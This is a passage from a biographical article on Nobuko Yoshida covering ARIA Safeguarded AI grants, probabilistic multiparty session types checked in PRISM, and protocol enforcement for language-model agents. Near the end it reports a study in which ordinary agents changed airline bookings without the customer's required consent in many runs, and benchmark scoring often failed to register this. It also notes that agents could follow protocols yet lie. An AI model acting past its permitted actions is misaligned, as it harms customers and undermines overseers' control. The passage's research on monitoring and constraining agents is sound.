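According to the University of Oxford, only Tony Hoare and Samson Abramsky had held the chair before her. Hoare developed Communicating Sequential Processes, another formal language for concurrent programs. Yoshida said on her appointment that she wanted to "seek a step change in communication and concurrent languages and systems" by working with others in the department. She also became a fellow of Wolfson College, and Imperial still lists her as a visiting researcher.

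She later became head of the department's Programming Languages research theme, which covers the theory, design and implementation of languages. With her appointment, women led five of the department's ten themes, according to the University of Oxford's *Nobuko Yoshida appointed to lead Programming Languages research theme*.

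## Probabilistic protocols and Safeguarded AI funding, 2024 to 2026

The session types described so far give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a session can deadlock. But real components sometimes fail, and a designer may want to know how likely a failure is to stop the whole session. Yoshida's group at Oxford added probabilities to session types to answer this. The work was partly funded by Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme.

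The programme's original idea was that powerful AI should run something like a power grid only if its decisions come with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee starts from a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid can behave. A safety specification states what is acceptable, for example that the chance of a blackout in a given year stays below some figure. Finally, a proof certificate shows that the AI's controller meets the specification within the world model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* requires certificates to be efficiently checkable, so an AI system can do the hard work of finding the proof without anyone having to trust that system.

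Protocol research fits this plan well. A set of local types is a small model of how several programs can interact, deadlock-freedom and liveness are specifications, and type checking confirms with little computation that a program behaves as its type describes. Session types mostly lacked a way to express uncertainty, and ARIA wanted its theory teams to find new ways to represent it.

### Two grants and a change of direction

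ARIA gave Yoshida £85,000 for a project called "Probabilistic Protocol Specification for Distributed Autonomous Processes". Its aim was a theory of probabilistic session types that could handle unpredictable autonomous components. The grant was the smallest of three Oxford grants listed in the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*, alongside £682,000 for Sam Staton and £234,000 for Alessandro Abate. The exact start date is unclear because Oxford's notice, which it corrected on 15 January 2025, gave the launch only as "later this year".

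A larger team began a second project in 2025. Yoshida leads it with Dave Parker, an Oxford professor and one of the developers of PRISM, a tool that computes the probability that a system satisfies a stated property. The project concerns AI that companies use to analyse and automate their business processes. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, the team planned to work with industrial partners to build probabilistic models of these processes, analyse them in PRISM and evaluate the AI against safety benchmarks. The team was one of nine that ARIA chose to apply the programme's ideas in particular fields. Oxford did not announce how much funding the team received.

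When Oxford announced the project in April 2025, Yoshida and Parker said in a joint comment that ARIA was "creating space to explore rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety", and that they wanted to provide quantitative guarantees to support safe deployment. They discussed the project's technical aims, but not how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition that would have given £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop specialised AI for finding proofs and models. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected and would probably soon be able to do this work. ARIA decided instead to expand the programme's mathematical toolkit, with a new scope that included software verification and "auditable multi-agent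 systems".

Nora Ammann, a later programme director, gave a further reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She explained that ARIA had hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind mathematical checks, but this now looked unlikely to come in time. The programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The £18 million went to the toolkit, and Ammann's list of possible applications includes the correctness of distributed protocols.

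Yoshida's subject therefore became more relevant to the programme, but her first grant was ending. By August 2026 ARIA had marked it "Closed", along with six of the other 21 theory projects. ARIA gives no reason. The programme's change of direction is an unlikely reason, because it brought more money to the toolkit, which includes the theory projects. The £85,000 grant probably just reached its planned end. It is less clear what happened to the business-process project. ARIA refocused the applications part of the programme, and no results have been found under the project's name.

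ARIA did help to pay for the work in *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026), where Junge, Lee and colleagues acknowledge two ARIA grants by number, alongside money from EPSRC, the European Union and the Simons Foundation. They don't name the projects, but the numbers probably belong to the two grants above, because the five authors include Yoshida, Parker and Joseph Paulus, who worked on the business-process project.

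### Adding a coin flip

The paper, which appeared in November 2026, adds one instruction, `flip`, to the language of processes. `flip(0.8){H ⇒ P | T ⇒ Q}` continues as `P` with probability 0.8 (heads) and as `Q` with probability 0.2 (tails).

The main example has a user, a server and a calculator. The user sends a number to the server, which forwards it to the calculator. The calculator adds one and sends the result to the user, who submits that as the next number. The calculator always works for numbers below 256. For larger ones it fails with probability 0.2 and reports an error to the server, which tries again:

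```
Calculator:  Server?(x)
             if x < 256:  User!(x+1)
             else:        flip(0.8){ H ⇒ User!(x+1)
                                     T ⇒ Server!error(x) }
             repeat
```

The number grows without limit, so this session has infinitely many states, and a tool can't visit them all. Junge and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a session will ever send a message that its receiver can't handle. They build a session that simulates a simple but fully general computer and sends such a message exactly when the computer halts, and no algorithm can always tell whether such a computer halts.

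The local type avoids the problem by leaving out the value of `x`:

```
Server?int
either  User!int
or      { 0.8: User!int,  0.2: Server!error }
repeat
```

The test `x < 256` has become a choice between two options with no probabilities attached, because the type no longer contains the information needed to decide it. The coin flip keeps its probabilities. The result is finite, and a computer can always decide whether a program has a given type.

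The type check also has to combine the two sides of a coin flip. Suppose a server is equally likely to be healthy or degraded. When healthy, it acknowledges a request with probability 0.9 and then sends "hi". When degraded, it acknowledges with probability 0.5 and then sends "lo". In either state, it otherwise sends an error. The combined type contains an acknowledgement with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, followed by an open choice between "hi" and "lo". This loses the information that "hi" is more likely. Earlier probabilistic systems would have rejected this server, including NomosPro, the language from which Junge and colleagues took the idea of the coin flip.

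Those earlier systems also don't compute the probability of a deadlock. Junge and colleagues can compute it because they work bottom-up, without a global type. For sessions that might get stuck, this method is more general than the top-down one, since Pischke and Yoshida's equivalence result covers only live sessions.

A receiver in this system can wait for several senders at once and take whichever message comes first. Yoshida and four colleagues have used types of this kind to model federated learning, in which many devices train a shared AI model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. The server needs to accept the updates in any order, since any device may finish first.

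### The worst case

Together, the local types form a Markov decision process, a model that mixes random steps with choices whose probabilities are not given. Here, those choices come from the omitted data and from timing, when more than one pair of participants is ready to communicate. A scheduler is a rule that settles all of these choices. Junge and colleagues calculate the probability of success under the worst possible scheduler, so the actual probability is at least that high.

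They do require the scheduler to be fair, much as the Rocq proof of liveness did. A participant with a choice to make must also eventually make it, but fairness doesn't restrict which option it picks.

The paper's opening example shows how the calculation works. A worker drives a counter up and down and decides from its data when to switch direction. Each switch down deadlocks the session with probability 0.1. Each switch up ends it successfully with probability 0.2. Let `d` be the highest possible probability of deadlock just before a switch down. Either this switch deadlocks, or it works (0.9), the next switch up doesn't end the session (0.8), and the worker is back where it started:

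`d = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × d`

This gives d = 0.1 / (1 − 0.72) = 5/14. The session therefore avoids deadlock with probability at least 9/14, or about 0.64, whatever values the counter takes.

Probabilities also help with liveness. A yes-or-no check would reject the calculator session, because the calculator could fail on every attempt and leave the user waiting forever. But the probability of n failures in a row is at most 0.2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so Junge and colleagues give the session a liveness probability of 1.

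In an extended version, each round begins with a 0.1 chance that the server upgrades to a fault-free mode. If it doesn't, the calculator has a 0.05 chance of a critical error, after which it and the server quit and leave the user in a deadlock. It also has a 0.05 chance of losing its connection, after which it and the server keep exchanging "retry" messages. The paper reports a probability of at least 0.69 for avoiding deadlock but only 0.526 for liveness, which is the chance that the upgrade comes before either fault, 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

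The gap between the two figures comes from the lost connection, which leaves the user waiting but is not a deadlock. The type treats reconnection as an open choice, so the worst scheduler never chooses it. If the designer had given reconnection any fixed probability above zero on each attempt, the participants would eventually reconnect.

Junge and colleagues prove that these bounds carry over from the types to the programs, though they can be much too pessimistic. In their example, a program sends its message correctly if a condition holds, and otherwise chooses with equal probability between the right recipient and one that doesn't exist. The condition is always true, so the program never fails, but the type doesn't account for the condition and guarantees only a 0.5 probability of success.

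### Translation into PRISM and benchmarks

PRISM works with numbered states rather than types, so the researchers wrote a translation. Each participant becomes a module with one variable that records how far it has got in its type. For the calculator, the states are:

| State | Step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | receive a number from the server | 1 |
| 1 | make the open choice | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | send the result to the user | 0 |
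| 3 | flip the coin | 4 (probability 0.8) or 5 (0.2) |
| 4 | send the result to the user | 0 |
| 5 | send an error to the server | 0 |

State 6 marks the end, but the calculator never reaches it. The sender's and receiver's modules must take each communication step together. PRISM normally lets a module act alone if no other module shares the action. Here, that would mean sending a message that nobody receives, so the translation adds a module that blocks such steps. Junge and colleagues prove that, with this addition, every step of the types matches a step in PRISM, and vice versa.

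PRISM can't impose fairness on communication while leaving the open choices unrestricted. This doesn't affect the deadlock check, because a run that deadlocks is finite and fairness only rules out certain infinite runs. For liveness, the researchers' tool, Prose, first finds all the states from which a fair scheduler could keep some participant waiting forever. It then uses PRISM to compute the highest probability of reaching one of them.

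They tested Prose on twelve small sessions, using a laptop. The times below cover the whole process, from working out the types to checking safety, deadlock and liveness:

| Session | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two buyers, with repeated negotiation | 15 | 0.61 s |
| Extended calculator | 43 | 0.63 s |
| Ten-participant worker system | 1,222 | 0.64 s |
| Dining philosophers | 19,579 | 1.26 s |

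The last of these is a standard test problem in which philosophers around a table compete for the forks they share with their neighbours. The time can grow exponentially with the number of participants, but often it doesn't, because having to wait for each other rules out some combinations of states. The worker system has over a million combinations in theory.

The researchers also compared checking the types with checking a program directly, using a session that computes factorials and sometimes fails. The direct check exceeded PRISM's default memory limit of about a gigabyte once the input reached 14. The type check still worked at 30, the largest input they tried. As expected, its bound was below the exact probability wherever both were available.

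These are good results for textbook problems. None of the twelve sessions contains an AI system, although the researchers used two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, to help write the software.

### What the bounds assume

A bound depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used to calculate it. The designer supplies the 0.2 for the calculator's failures, and the method cannot check it. The calculation also assumes that each probabilistic choice is independent of earlier ones, which may be reasonable for a faulty network but is doubtful for a language model. A model that misreads a particular request may misread it again on every retry, so the user could wait forever even though the session's calculated liveness is 1.

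A cautious designer could avoid assigning probabilities by replacing the coin flip with an open choice. The worst scheduler would then choose failure every time, and the guaranteed liveness would fall to zero. So to get a useful guarantee about an AI component, someone has to measure how often it fails and show that the failures don't cluster.

The theory also requires a fixed set of participants who communicate synchronously. It does not yet cover message queues or participants who join midway, which Junge and colleagues leave for later work.

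Like earlier session types, these types don't check whether what a message says is right. An AI agent could follow its protocol and still give bad advice or lie.

### Protocols for language-model agents

Even so, checking the protocol seems worthwhile. Developers increasingly build systems in which several language-model agents exchange messages and call other software. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) compares nine protocols for such agents and finds no universally accepted standard. Agents can also do damage by taking a permitted action at the wrong time, which a protocol can prevent.

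The clearest evidence is *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a software library that draws on session types. A language model can't pass a type check, so Concordat enforces the protocol while the model runs, much as Yoshida's monitors did for the ocean observatory. But Concordat mainly acts a step earlier than those monitors, by offering the model only the tools that the protocol allows at that moment.

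Sikaroudi tested Concordat on 50 simulated airline tasks. The airline's rules require the customer to say "yes" before the agent changes a booking. The simulated customers pushed back the first time an agent asked, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with the older model GPT-4.1, and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent never made a change without a "yes". With GPT-4.1, it completed 22 tasks and the ordinary agent completed 20. With Haiku, it completed 105 runs and the ordinary agent completed 112. Neither difference in completion is statistically significant.

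Concordat's perfect score was guaranteed, because the same test for "yes" unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The more informative finding is how often the ordinary agent broke a rule in its instructions. The benchmark's own scoring mostly didn't reflect this. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation still received full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. The test for "yes" is also crude. Sikaroudi points out that it would accept "yes, but not that one", so the protocol can control when the agent may act, but what the customer meant has to be established some other way.

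*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) addresses deadlocks between agents. Its system, ZipperGen, starts from a description of the whole workflow and projects it onto each agent, as in Yoshida's top-down method. In one example, a planner may ask a human reviewer to criticise a plan while another agent carries it out. A coordinator collects both results, but it isn't told whether to wait for a review. Classical projection would reject such a workflow, whereas ZipperGen adds a message from the planner telling the coordinator which branch was taken.

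Bollig and colleagues proved that the projected programs never deadlock, and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee holds for any well-formed workflow, even one that a language model writes while the system is running. They treat each call to a model as a black box and do not claim that its answer is correct.

Language models can also help to write protocols. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system, cited in *Concordat*, that uses multiparty session types to constrain a model as it writes refinements of a protocol.

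Neither Concordat nor ZipperGen calculates probabilities. Combining them with the method of Junge and colleagues would let a designer estimate how likely a team of unreliable agents is to finish its work, if someone can first measure how often each agent fails.
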